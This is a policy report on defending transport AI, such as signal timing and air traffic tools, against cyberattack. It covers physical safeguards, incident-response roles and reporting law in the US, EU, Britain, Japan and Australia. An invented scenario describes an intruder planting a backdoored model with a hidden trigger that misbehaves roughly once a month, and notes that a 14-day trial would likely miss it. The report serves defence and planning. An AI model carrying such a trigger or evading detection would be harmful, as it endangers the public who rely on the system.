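The operator might fit gears that keep the shuttle to 5 metres per second on level road instead of 10, and put a 4-metre crushable buffer in front of the barrier. The average deceleration in the buffer is

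$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

where *v* is the speed on impact and *d* is the buffer's length. At 10 metres per second the passengers would undergo 12.5 m/s², more than the force of gravity. At 5 metres per second it would be about 3.1 m/s², similar to a bus braking hard. An attacker could control the AI, the brake device and every other computer on board, and the shuttle would still stop without a serious crash.

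The main advantage of this method is that the operator doesn't have to predict how an attacker will get in. Nobody knows which software flaws AI tools will uncover next year, but exploiting them won't alter the gears. The method also directs money towards preventing the few outcomes that matter most, money an operator might otherwise spend patching hundreds of minor weaknesses.

This approach costs money, and not only for the buffer. Halving the shuttle's speed doubles the journey time on every trip, from 100 to 200 seconds per kilometre. The analysis needs people who know the equipment and people who know how attackers work, and a small city may employ neither. The analysis can also cover only what those people can imagine. The designers in Hong Kong planned carefully for the failure of two computers and still missed the crossover.

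Old equipment makes physical changes harder. An operator may have lost the drawings, and altering a certified railway interlocking can mean repeating its safety approval. Yet some old equipment already has the physical limits recommended in the method, and operators remove them when they replace relays with software. Before modernising, an operator could list those limits with little effort and require the new system to keep them.

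The hardest objection is that some harms cannot be prevented by a physical limit. A mechanical stop can cap a shuttle's speed, but no mechanism can keep a city's signals from being badly timed or detect false traffic on an aircraft's display. Operators can still reduce such harms by leaving spare capacity. For instance, an air traffic authority could admit fewer aircraft to a sector than its controllers can handle on a good day, but this would cause delays every day, even if no one ever attacked.

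## Who responds to an attack in the United States

In the US, the response to an attack can involve operators, vendors, industry groups and at least five federal bodies. For example, a city may own the traffic signals while a software company runs the AI that times them, and federal agents may already be tracking the attacker. Federal rules cover railways and aviation in much more detail than city streets.

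### Why nobody can respond alone

Suppose an AI that controls traffic signals starts giving long green lights to empty roads. The operator's staff can disconnect it, and they know which junctions ambulances need most, but they usually can't tell whether someone has altered the model. The vendor can check, because it has earlier copies of the model file and a record of who logged in. Neither can find out who rented the server the intruder used, but the FBI can, by taking a court order to the hosting company.

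Clues to an attack may also be scattered across cities. If a hidden trigger makes the model misbehave about once a month in each city, an engineer in one city will see a single incident and may blame a dirty camera. If the vendor serves 30 cities and all of them report these incidents to the same place, about one report will arrive each day, and somebody should notice the pattern. But a city or company that reports a problem risks embarrassment, lawsuits and attention from regulators. For that reason, much of the American system is designed to make reporting less risky.

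| Organisation | Main part in a response | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Disconnects the AI and keeps traffic moving | Usually can't inspect the model |
| Vendor | Examines the model and login records, and closes the intruder's way in | Has a commercial interest in playing down the problem |
| ISAC | Passes warnings between its members | Can't order anyone to act |
| CISA | Helps victims remove intruders and warns other likely targets | Its binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies |
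| Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Sets security requirements for railways, transit, airports and airlines | Its rail and aviation requirements don't cover city traffic signals |
| Department of Transportation (DOT) | Regulates transport safety and advises road agencies | Offers cities guidance more than orders |
| FAA | Runs air traffic control and regulates the cybersecurity of civil aircraft | Covers aviation only |
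| FBI | Investigates the attacker and gathers evidence | Doesn't repair the victim's systems |

Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI leads the pursuit of the attacker, while CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), leads technical help for the victim. DHS and DOT share responsibility for the transport sector as a whole, according to GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit of the FAA and TSA.

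An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) lets organisations in one sector exchange warnings about attacks. Aviation, public transport and surface transport each have their own. A city traffic department might instead belong to the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments. CISA stopped funding that centre in September 2025, and the centre now charges for membership, so some small cities may no longer receive its warnings.

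CISA now has less help to offer. *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reported in November that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce under President Trump. It also ended six free security assessments for infrastructure operators, which the head of the OT Cyber Coalition blamed on "severe budget cuts" (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). As of September, CISA planned to hire about 250 people (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*), but new staff take time to train. A city should find out what help it would get before an attack happens.

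### TSA's requirements for railways and airlines

TSA can issue security directives without the long public consultation that precedes most federal rules. Its first rail directives, in December 2021, required covered railways and transit agencies to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, prepare a response plan, look for vulnerabilities and report incidents to CISA within 24 hours. A further directive in October 2022 required covered operators to separate office networks from operational ones, control who can log in, monitor their systems continuously and install security updates promptly. These measures would make it harder for someone who broke into an AI planning tool on the office network to reach the signalling.

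TSA's directives expire unless it renews them, and it has changed their terms when doing so, so a railway has to check which version applies. In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent rule that would require a full programme for managing cyber risk. TSA estimated that the rule would cover 73 freight railways and 34 passenger railways and transit agencies. A small railway that the rule doesn't cover could still use the same AI dispatching software as a large one that it does.

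In March 2023, TSA issued an emergency amendment that required airports and airlines to protect their critical systems. TSA's definition of these systems includes any IT, OT or business service whose compromise could disrupt operations. An AI tool that assigns crews to flights would probably qualify, even though it does not control an aircraft.

The amendment also confused people about which agency was in charge. Three of the 11 aviation organisations GAO interviewed said they had expected such requirements to come from the FAA. TSA clarified in February 2024 that the amendment excluded anything that contributes to an aircraft's airworthiness. Later that year, Congress gave the FAA exclusive authority to regulate the cybersecurity of civil aircraft.

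If an attacker compromised SMART, the FAA would be the victim, the operator and the main aviation safety authority. TSA and the FAA agree that TSA has no role in securing air traffic control's ground systems. The FAA would have to report the incident to CISA, as federal civilian agencies must already do.

### The reporting rule that hasn't taken effect

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 to extend mandatory reporting well beyond federal agencies. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for a final one. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November.

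Once the rule takes effect, the organisations it covers will have 72 hours to report an incident after they reasonably believe it has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Mascellino writes that only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA until then, but this seems to overlook the railways that TSA's directives require to report there. In the meantime, these federal rules don't require a city's traffic department to report, but it may do so voluntarily.

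CISA's proposed reporting rule would cover local governments that serve at least 50,000 people. It would also cover break-ins through a cloud provider or other supplier, which is how an attacker would probably reach a cloud-based signal AI. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope, so the final rule may leave out some of these cities or incidents. Cities that the rule does cover will face little pressure from CISA, because the law exempts local governments from the subpoenas that CISA can use against companies that fail to report.

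An operator may also have to report the same attack to several authorities. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Duplicate reporting matters most on the first day of an incident, when the people filling in the forms are often the ones who understand the system.

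CISA has revised its voluntary reporting form to ask whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. An operator who suspects an AI component was involved would need to add details that those categories don't capture, such as which version of the model was running and what data it received.

### Legal protection for sharing threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. People often call it CISA 2015, but it is separate from the agency CISA. The protection expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. Banks, utilities and other industries want it to last through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

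The act has already lapsed once, during the government shutdown of 2025 (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, says any long-term renewal must include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The dispute has little to do with transport, but another lapse could slow a warning about a transport AI. Without the act, a vendor's lawyers might take a day to approve a message they could otherwise have approved in an hour.

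The act's protection from lawsuits covers private companies and, among public bodies, only those that provide utilities such as water and power. It would therefore help the vendor of a signal AI more clearly than the city that uses it.

### The successor to the advisory council

Operators and agencies also need a place to plan before an attack. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let agencies such as the FBI and CISA discuss attacks and weaknesses with infrastructure owners, according to CyberScoop. The Trump administration ended CIPAC in March 2025. Industry representatives said their sectors then stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive.

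In a notice dated 1 July 2026, DHS announced a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026) summarises the notice. ANCHOR-CI will have councils for individual sectors, cross-sector problems, industries and regions. A regional council could suit city traffic signals, because the city, the state highway department and the ambulance service could all take part. DHS set up ANCHOR-CI for two years and can renew it. In September, CISA was still putting the structure in place.

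Industries chose their own representatives under CIPAC, whereas CISA has the final say over who joins the new councils. FDD (2026) argues that this could let CISA bring people together faster. The change could also leave out critics whom an industry would have chosen.

FDD writes that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections, but Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks the liability protections that companies relied on. The two may be referring to different protections, since CIPAC also exempted meetings from federal transparency rules. An operator should get legal advice before describing an unrepaired weakness at a council meeting.

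Some operators have also formed an industry coalition, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which wants to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*).

### CISA's AI playbook and the planned AI-ISAC

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. It explains how companies, agencies and foreign partners can share information about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. They do this through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which CISA and private companies plan and respond together.

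The playbook covers early warnings, such as suspicious activity around a model, and details of a confirmed incident or vulnerability. A checklist helps the sender describe what happened and which AI system it affected. The sender uses a colour code that security teams already use to mark how widely CISA may share the information. CISA can then compare it with other reports, warn likely victims and coordinate a response.

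Following the playbook is voluntary. It doesn't create a duty to report or replace existing duties, and CISA can't use it to make a vendor hand over a model. That probably makes companies more willing to join, but a vendor with something to hide can choose not to share it.

CISA and its partners ran two discussion exercises in 2024 to prepare the playbook. The first, in June at a Microsoft office in Virginia, simulated an attack involving an AI system and tested how government and industry would share information and work together. The second, in September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies training data, simulated an AI incident in financial services. A financial scenario can show whether the right people contact each other, but a bank can often halt transactions while it investigates a suspected problem with its AI. An exercise for transport would also need to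 test how a city would keep thousands of cars moving while it investigates.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, led by DHS, to share information about AI security threats across all critical sectors. Such a centre could help when several industries use the same model. For example, a bank might discover tampering in a vision model that a railway also uses to detect obstacles. But the railway's own ISAC would still be the better place to ask whether other railways have had a similar signalling fault, and neither centre could order anyone to switch off a model.

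### GAO's audit of the FAA and TSA

GAO published its audit on 16 July 2026, about two months before the FAA began using SMART. It therefore doesn't assess SMART, but it does assess how well the FAA was protecting the networks around it. The FAA had fully implemented three of the seven objectives in its plan to protect and defend its systems. The seven were:

1. Gather, share and report intelligence about threats.
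2. Monitor systems, detect attacks and respond to them.
3. Control and watch users who have special access.
4. Detect and mitigate threats from inside and outside.
5. Use cybersecurity research across the agency.
6. Keep security controls in line with NIST standards.
7. Develop a zero trust architecture, in which nobody gets access just for being inside the network.

The number of finished objectives, three out of seven, is a poor measure of the FAA's security because the objectives differ in importance and a partly finished one may still stop an intruder. It is more revealing that only one of the seven FAA offices responsible for the strategy could show that it had monitored its own progress. Without that monitoring, the agency's leaders could not have known which protections were unfinished.

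The zero trust plan also had gaps. It fully matched only three of the seven steps NIST recommends for the transition and lacked details for the FAA's research systems. But the FAA's processes for certifying aircraft and authorising its own systems followed all the key security practices GAO checked. In March 2026 the FAA updated its strategy and planned a central way to track progress.

GAO was more critical of TSA's planning. TSA's cybersecurity roadmap dates from 2018, no longer matches the DHS strategy and doesn't name the offices that should carry it out. Three of the 11 organisations GAO interviewed had trouble understanding TSA's role in aviation cybersecurity. The sample was too small to represent the industry, but included an airline, an industry group and a manufacturer of aircraft electronics.

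The FAA and TSA met all eight of GAO's recommended practices for cooperation. They work through the Aviation Cyber Initiative, a task force that they lead with the Department of Defense. Good cooperation between agencies does not guarantee that an airline will know whom to call about an attack.

GAO made five recommendations, and the departments in charge of the FAA and TSA agreed to them all. GAO recommended that TSA update its roadmap and define who does what. It recommended that the FAA report all its cybersecurity spending, add the missing detail to its zero trust plan, bring that plan into line with NIST's advice, and make sure it carries out the monitoring in its new strategy.

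### An invented attack, hour by hour

A hypothetical city of 300,000 people uses a cloud-based AI service to set how long lights stay green at 120 intersections. The control cabinet at each intersection limits green lights to between 10 and 50 seconds and holds a stored timing plan. The vendor also serves 30 other cities.

At 7:40 on a Tuesday morning, an ambulance dispatcher phones the traffic centre because crews keep meeting red lights on the way to the hospital. The duty engineer sees that the AI is reporting heavy traffic on a side road that a separate camera shows to be empty. The same thing is happening at nine junctions, which makes a broken sensor a less likely explanation.

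At 7:50 the engineer disconnects the service, and the cabinets return to their stored plans. The city can do this because it owns the signals, but the engineer needs written authority to act without first reaching a director. If the state owns some signals, the city and state should agree in advance on who can disconnect them. The vendor's contract may also let it suspend the service. CISA can advise the city to disconnect but can't order it to. Investigators sometimes prefer to watch an intruder for a while, but the city would have good reason to refuse while ambulances are waiting.

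The engineer doesn't need proof of an attack before switching to the stored plans. If the suspicion is wrong and the plans delay 60,000 vehicles by 20 seconds each, the total delay is about 333 vehicle-hours. That is small enough to accept in order to remove a possible attacker from 120 junctions.

By 8:15 the traffic centre has told the ambulance service, police, fire brigade and bus operator that the signals are on fixed timings. The engineer then phones the vendor's security team on a number from the contract, because an intruder might be reading messages in the support system.

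The city then saves evidence by copying the cabinet logs, camera footage and records of the commands it received. It asks the vendor to keep the model file, its input data and the login records. Nobody should reload the model yet, even though that might seem the quickest repair, because it could erase the altered version. Each side also records a cryptographic hash of its files, a short code that would change if anyone edited them later. Under CISA's proposed reporting rule, an organisation would have to keep such records for at least two years.

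At 10:30 the vendor finds that someone used a support account from an unfamiliar address early on Sunday and installed a new model. The city now reasonably believes that an attack took place. If the CIRCIA rule were in force and covered the city, the city would have to report the attack by 10:30 on Friday. Without the rule, the city calls CISA and the FBI voluntarily. It may still have to tell its state. Since 2025, for example, New York has required municipalities to report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

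By noon the urgent question is whether the intruder also changed the model in the other 30 cities. The vendor knows which cities these are and can check their files fastest, but it may hesitate for fear of lawsuits. The attacked city can warn its ISAC and CISA, which can alert the others without naming it. If the vendor does hesitate, this warning may be the only way the other cities find out that day.

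### What the city should see before it reconnects the AI

The vendor may offer a clean model by Wednesday. The city should first ask for evidence on each of these points:

1. The vendor knows how the intruder got in, has closed that route and has replaced every password and key that the intruder could have copied.
2. The model comes from a copy made before the break-in, and its hash matches a record that the intruder couldn't reach.
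3. The clean model makes sensible choices when engineers replay Tuesday's data, and the vendor can explain why the altered one did not.
4. The vehicle data agrees with detectors in the street.
5. The limits, stored plans and conflict monitor settings in the cabinets match the city's offline records.
6. The model has run for a trial period without control of the lights while engineers compared its choices with the traffic.

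The trial could easily miss a backdoor, so the check on the model's origin still matters. If the trigger appears at random about once every 30 days, the chance that a 14-day trial misses it is $e^{-14/30}$, or about 63%. The city should then reconnect a few junctions at a time, starting away from the hospital.

The next table shows where the city would rely on its own arrangements. "Gap" means that none of the federal rules described above assigns the task to anyone in this incident, though a state law or contract might.

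| Task | Who would do it here | What assigns the task |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the AI | City's duty engineer | Gap: the city's ownership gives it the power, but its own procedures have to name the person |
| Report to CISA | City | Voluntary until the CIRCIA rule takes effect, and then only if the rule covers the city |
| Report to the FBI | City or vendor | Voluntary |
| Report to the state | City | State law, where there is one |
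| Warn the other 30 cities | Vendor | Gap |
| Keep the evidence | City and vendor, each for its own systems | Gap until the CIRCIA rule takes effect |
| Approve the restart | City's chief traffic engineer | Gap |

The vendor shouldn't approve the restart alone, because it loses money while the service is off. A small city may not employ anyone who can evaluate an AI model, so it might need an outside tester or an engineer from a larger city. The city can write that arrangement into the contract, along with the vendor's duties to keep evidence and warn other customers, and it will have the most bargaining power before it signs.

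## Who responds to an attack in Europe and other countries

If the hypothetical city were in the European Union, the law would assign some of the jobs that an American city has to cover by contract. The vendor would probably have to report the break-in and, where appropriate, tell its other customers, but the city would still have to decide who disconnects the AI and who approves its restart. Britain, Japan and Australia divide the work differently, and the differences matter most while nobody knows whether the cause is an attack or a fault.

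### Reporting under NIS2

The EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services is the NIS2 directive of 2022. In transport it covers airlines, airports, air traffic control, railway companies, road authorities that control traffic, and operators of intelligent transport systems, though it generally exempts small organisations. Covered organisations must report significant incidents to their country's computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or another authority the country has chosen.

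| Deadline | What the organisation sends |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | An early warning, including whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may feel the effects |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | A first assessment of the severity and impact, with any technical traces of the intruder |
| One month after the 72-hour notification | A final report on the likely cause, the damage and the repairs |

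If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within a month of dealing with the incident. The response team should reply to the early warning within 24 hours if it can.

In the invented attack, the engineer saw at 7:50 on Tuesday that nine junctions were responding to traffic that wasn't there, but the vendor did not find the intruder until 10:30. NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data or services, so the reporting period can start before anyone has found an intruder. A cautious city would count from 7:50 and send its early warning by 7:50 on Wednesday, saying that it suspected a malicious act but couldn't confirm one.

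However, NIS2 might not cover the city. It exempts public bodies for which traffic management is a non-essential part of their work, and each country decides whether to include local government. NIS2 is more likely to cover the vendor, as a provider of cloud or managed services. Countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law and many were late, so an operator has to check the rules in each country where it works.

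### National teams, EU-CyCLONe and the reserve

Suppose the vendor's 30 other customers were spread over eight EU countries. The national response teams would compare technical evidence through the CSIRTs Network, for example by circulating the hash of the altered model file. If the attack became a large-scale crisis, the national authorities that manage such crises would coordinate through EU-CyCLONe, which also advises political leaders. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports both networks. Neither network can log in to a city's signal system or order a railway to stop using a model.

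A country that runs short of specialists can ask the EU Cybersecurity Reserve for help. The Cyber Solidarity Act created the reserve in 2025, and it consists of private companies under contract to help after serious incidents. A railway can't call them itself, because the request has to come from a national authority, an EU body or an associated country outside the EU. ENISA received €36 million to run the reserve for three years, which is roughly €440,000 a year per member state, so the reserve could not support many long investigations at once. Its companies may also be better at tracing an intruder through office computers than at finding a backdoor in a neural network.

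The closest published test of these arrangements for transport is Cyber Europe 2018, an ENISA exercise in which about 900 specialists from 30 countries dealt with simulated attacks on airports and airlines. It predates NIS2 and the reserve, and ENISA evaluated the exercise itself. Later rounds focused on health care in 2022 and energy in 2024. EU-CyCLONe's members also regularly hold BlueOLEx, an exercise for senior officials. No published European exercise appears to have simulated a compromised transport AI, and there seems to be no public evaluation of how the reserve performed in a transport attack.

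In September 2025, a ransomware attack on Collins Aerospace's check-in software disrupted airports. ENISA publicly confirmed the type of attack within three days. The European networks may have helped to diagnose the problem, but the airports relied on the supplier and on staff working with pen and paper to get running again.

### Sector exchange in rail and aviation

European railways buy signalling from a small number of manufacturers, so a weakness that one railway finds may well exist in several others. The European Rail ISAC lets infrastructure managers and train operators warn each other about such weaknesses. Membership is voluntary, and the ISAC can't require a member to disclose a problem or fix one. It doesn't appear to have published figures on how quickly warnings reach members or how many members act on them.

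In aviation, the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) oversees binding information security rules known as Part-IS. They have applied to airports and to aircraft designers and manufacturers since October 2025, and to airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic services since February 2026. Each organisation must identify the information systems that could affect flight safety, assess the risks, including those from suppliers, and prepare to detect and respond to incidents.

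Under Part-IS, an organisation must report an incident or vulnerability that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, normally within 72 hours. This includes vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited. If a European air traffic service used a planning tool like SMART and found that outsiders could edit the tool's weather data, it might have to report the weakness before anyone had sent a false forecast.

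An older EU law requires aviation organisations to report safety occurrences, also within 72 hours, whatever the cause. They would therefore have to report an AI fault that put two aircraft too close together, even if nobody had classified it as a cybersecurity incident. Someone would then have to connect the safety and cybersecurity reports, because a safety investigator may not know that a cybersecurity team is studying the same software.

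### How the AI Act treats road traffic

The EU's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. A system can fall into this category because of its use, and Annex III lists AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, along with similar uses in water, gas, heating, electricity and critical digital infrastructure. Developers of such systems have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and test for accuracy. They also have to protect the system against attacks on its training data, model and inputs, which directly covers two of the three forms of compromise. The Act's more general cybersecurity requirement covers the third, in which an attacker replaces the outputs.

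The EU AI Act is less clear about which traffic AI counts as a safety component. The 2024 text defines one as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A model that holds a red light when it detects a pedestrian in the road plainly qualifies. A model that chooses green times may also qualify, since a bad choice can delay an ambulance. But the Act's introduction describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it and are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A vendor could argue that its optimiser is not a safety component because it exists to reduce queues, while the conflict monitor provides the safety.

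That argument would be more convincing for a model that can only choose the next signal phase than for one that can shorten a yellow light. A city could avoid the dispute by requiring the same protections in its contract, however the law classifies the model.

The EU changed the dates in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The table combines the dates in SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* with how the Act treats transport.

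| AI system | How the Act classifies it | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in road traffic management | By use, under Annex III | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Safety component of a product such as a lift | By product, under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of a train, aircraft or car | By product, in a separate part of Annex I | Through rail, aviation and vehicle law, when the EU updates the detailed rules |

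Trains, aircraft and cars are regulated differently because each already has its own approval system. An aircraft maker, for instance, must satisfy EASA before anyone can fly the aircraft. If the AI Act applied in full as well, a second authority might demand different tests of the same component. Most of the Act therefore doesn't apply to these products directly. Instead, the EU must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for each sector.

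This avoids contradictory approvals, but it means the 2028 date doesn't by itself oblige a train manufacturer to protect an obstacle-detection model against poisoned data. That obligation has to come from a railway rule, and developers of driverless trains have already found that rail standards barely cover AI perception. Until the EU updates the railway rules, railways have to rely on general safety law and NIS2.

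Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives standards bodies time to write technical standards for developers. That is reasonable, since a duty to be "robust" means little without an agreed test. But it also means cities will buy and install traffic AI for another 16 months before the duties begin. The 2024 text largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. SRD Rechtsanwälte notes that the cut-off for existing systems has moved with the new deadlines, so a signal AI installed in 2027 might escape the full duties for years.

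The Act also requires developers to report malfunctions of high-risk AI that lead to death, serious harm to health or property, or "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, among other harms. The duty applies even if nobody has proved an attack. Developers normally have up to 15 days, but only ten after a death and two after such a disruption. The duty depends on the high-risk classification, so for road traffic it presumably has no effect before December 2027. Even then, a traffic jam that clears within hours is not irreversible, so the developer might have to report it only if someone came to serious harm, such as a patient in a delayed ambulance.

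### Britain's current law and the bill before Parliament

Britain still uses regulations from 2018 that it based on the EU's earlier cybersecurity directive. Transport operators covered by them must report an incident to their regulator within 72 hours. But according to the UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025), if an intruder breaks into an operator's network and could block access to it, the operator doesn't have to report this until the service is disrupted. That would include a hacker who disabled a railway's interlock and waited. The regulations also cover only the road authorities with the busiest networks, which leaves out an ordinary city's traffic signals.

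The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would close much of the gap. Operators would send a brief notification within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, each to the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) at the same time. They would report any incident that affected the operation or security of the systems behind an essential service and had, or was likely to have, a significant impact. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes the Bill as narrower than NIS2 and less prescriptive about protective measures.

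The Bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Lords was due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after it passes, the reporting duties will need further regulations, including thresholds for a "significant" impact. The government says the thresholds will address a main complaint in its review of the 2018 regulations, that operators can't tell which incidents they must report.

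The Bill would set a lower reporting threshold for data centres than for railways. A data centre would have to report an incident that "could have had" a significant impact, whereas a railway would report only one whose impact was, or was likely to be, significant. If both narrowly avoided a serious failure of the same AI service, the data centre might be the only one required to report it.

Vendors of digital and managed services would also have to tell any customers who had probably been affected by an incident. In the invented attack, this would partly settle who warns the other 30 cities. But the duty begins after the vendor submits its full report, which could be as late as 10:30 on Friday. The other cities might therefore run an altered model for three more days without the vendor breaking this rule. A faster warning would depend on the contract or on the NCSC.

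A genuine warning can also look like a fraud, particularly if it asks the recipient to change a password. Business Quarter cites a survey in which 46% of 1,000 British adults had questioned whether a message was genuine. The survey came from Exclaimer, which sells email software, and covered the general public rather than traffic engineers. The accompanying advice to agree on a trusted channel beforehand is still sound, and a city could start by keeping the vendor's emergency number on paper.

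### Should incident reports ask about AI?

In February 2026, Members of Parliament debated amendments tabled by Iqbal Mohamed that would have required incident reports to describe any machine-learning system involved. When deciding whether an incident was significant enough to report, operators and vendors would also have had to consider whether such a system had failed in a way new to the sector, even if someone had prevented the harm. Another amendment would have required the technical details to be sent within 72 hours to the AI Security Institute, a government research body.

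Ben Spencer, speaking for the opposition, said the amendments would provide evidence about the size of the problem. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to accept them. He called the Bill "technology-agnostic" and argued that it named no other sources of risk and that singling out AI would give it undue priority (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026).

Narayan's objection has some merit as an argument against giving AI special weight when deciding which incidents are serious, because a train collision is equally bad whatever software caused it. It is a weaker argument against including a question about the model on the incident report form. An operator that already has to describe the nature of an incident could add the model's version in a minute, and without that detail an official comparing reports from two railways might not notice that both used the same model.

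The government later changed its position somewhat. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment meant to improve its understanding of how AI cybersecurity incidents occur. Consultation and further regulations are to follow, so operators don't yet know what they would have to provide. The government also proposed limiting international information sharing under the Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This would exclude Japan, which makes and exports trains.

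In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of powers to halt deployment. The committee was writing about the most capable general-purpose models, so a law based on its advice could leave out a small model that counts cars at a junction.

### Japan acts against the attacker's servers

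Japan's active cyber defence law, passed in May 2025, allows the state to act before an attack succeeds. When the police or the military see signs of a serious attack, they may enter the attacker's server and delete harmful programs. The cabinet decided in March 2026 to begin these operations on 1 October, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to begin active cyber defense operations in October* (2026).

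Japan's new law also places obligations on infrastructure companies designated under an earlier economic security law (Baker McKenzie, 2025). These companies must report incidents, and a new council will share information between government and industry. *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense* adds that the government will be able to promptly ask operators to deal with newly discovered flaws. It can also ask a vendor to fix its product. Takase writes in *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law* that such requests aren't binding, though vendors must make reasonable efforts to respond.

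Deleting a program from a hostile server could stop an attack on a railway without anyone touching the railway's equipment, but it would not repair an AI model that the attacker had already altered. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so the server may belong to another victim, perhaps a hospital that depends on it. Such operations are too new for a published evaluation, and successful ones may stay secret.

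### Australia can step into an operator's system

Under Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, if a serious cyberattack threatens the country's stability, defence or security, a minister can authorise officials to demand information from an operator or order it to act. As a last resort, the minister can authorise the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency, to intervene directly in the operator's computers. The prime minister and the defence minister must agree to this, and the operator must be unwilling or unable to deal with the attack.

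The intervention power would help if a private operator refused to disconnect a compromised AI because each hour offline cost it money. Using the power on a railway interlocking is more dangerous. Government specialists may know malware well but know very little about the points at a particular station, and removing an infected file could also change software that engineers had tested and approved as a whole. Railway staff would need to stop the trains first and retest the interlocking afterwards. There appears to be no public record of the power being used, so there is no evidence of how well it works on transport equipment.

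### Duties, powers and unexplained faults

| System | Must operators report? | Can the state act in an operator's system? | Does an AI fault count without a proven attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, under NIS2 | Yes, starting within 24 hours | National authorities can give binding instructions, but NIS2 doesn't let them take over | Yes, if it compromises a service or its data and is significant |
| Britain now | Yes, within 72 hours, once service is disrupted | Regulators can inspect and order improvements | Probably, if it disrupts the service enough |
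| Britain under the Bill | Yes, starting within 24 hours | Ministers could give orders on national security grounds | Yes, if it significantly affects operations |
| Japan | Yes, for designated companies | The new powers are aimed at attackers' servers | Probably not under this law |
| Australia | Yes, within 12 hours for the most serious incidents | Yes, as a last resort | Not as a cyber incident |

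All of these systems make reporting compulsory for at least some transport operators, whereas the broad American duty still lacks a final rule. But a duty to report doesn't guarantee a useful report. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law* noted that it was still unclear what Japanese operators had to report and when. An operator facing a fine may also send a vague report on time and learn the important facts a week later.

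The last column matters most for AI, because operators can easily mistake tampering for drift or a bad sensor. Japan's law concerns "unlawful acts" against important computers, and Australia's definition of a cyber incident requires unauthorised access, modification or interference. An operator in either country could reasonably decide that a model's faulty behaviour didn't meet the definition, although separate safety laws might still require a report if someone was in danger. The European and British approach suits this problem better because it starts from the effect on the service, but it will also produce reports about ordinary breakdowns that someone has to review.

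Even that approach can miss a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave about once a month in each city, because no single city has a disruption significant enough to report. NIS2 allows voluntary reports of minor incidents and near misses, but a city engineer has little reason to file one about a two-minute delay. The vendor is better placed to find the pattern if its contracts require cities to report every unexplained choice the model makes to the vendor, and require the vendor to share the results with all of them.
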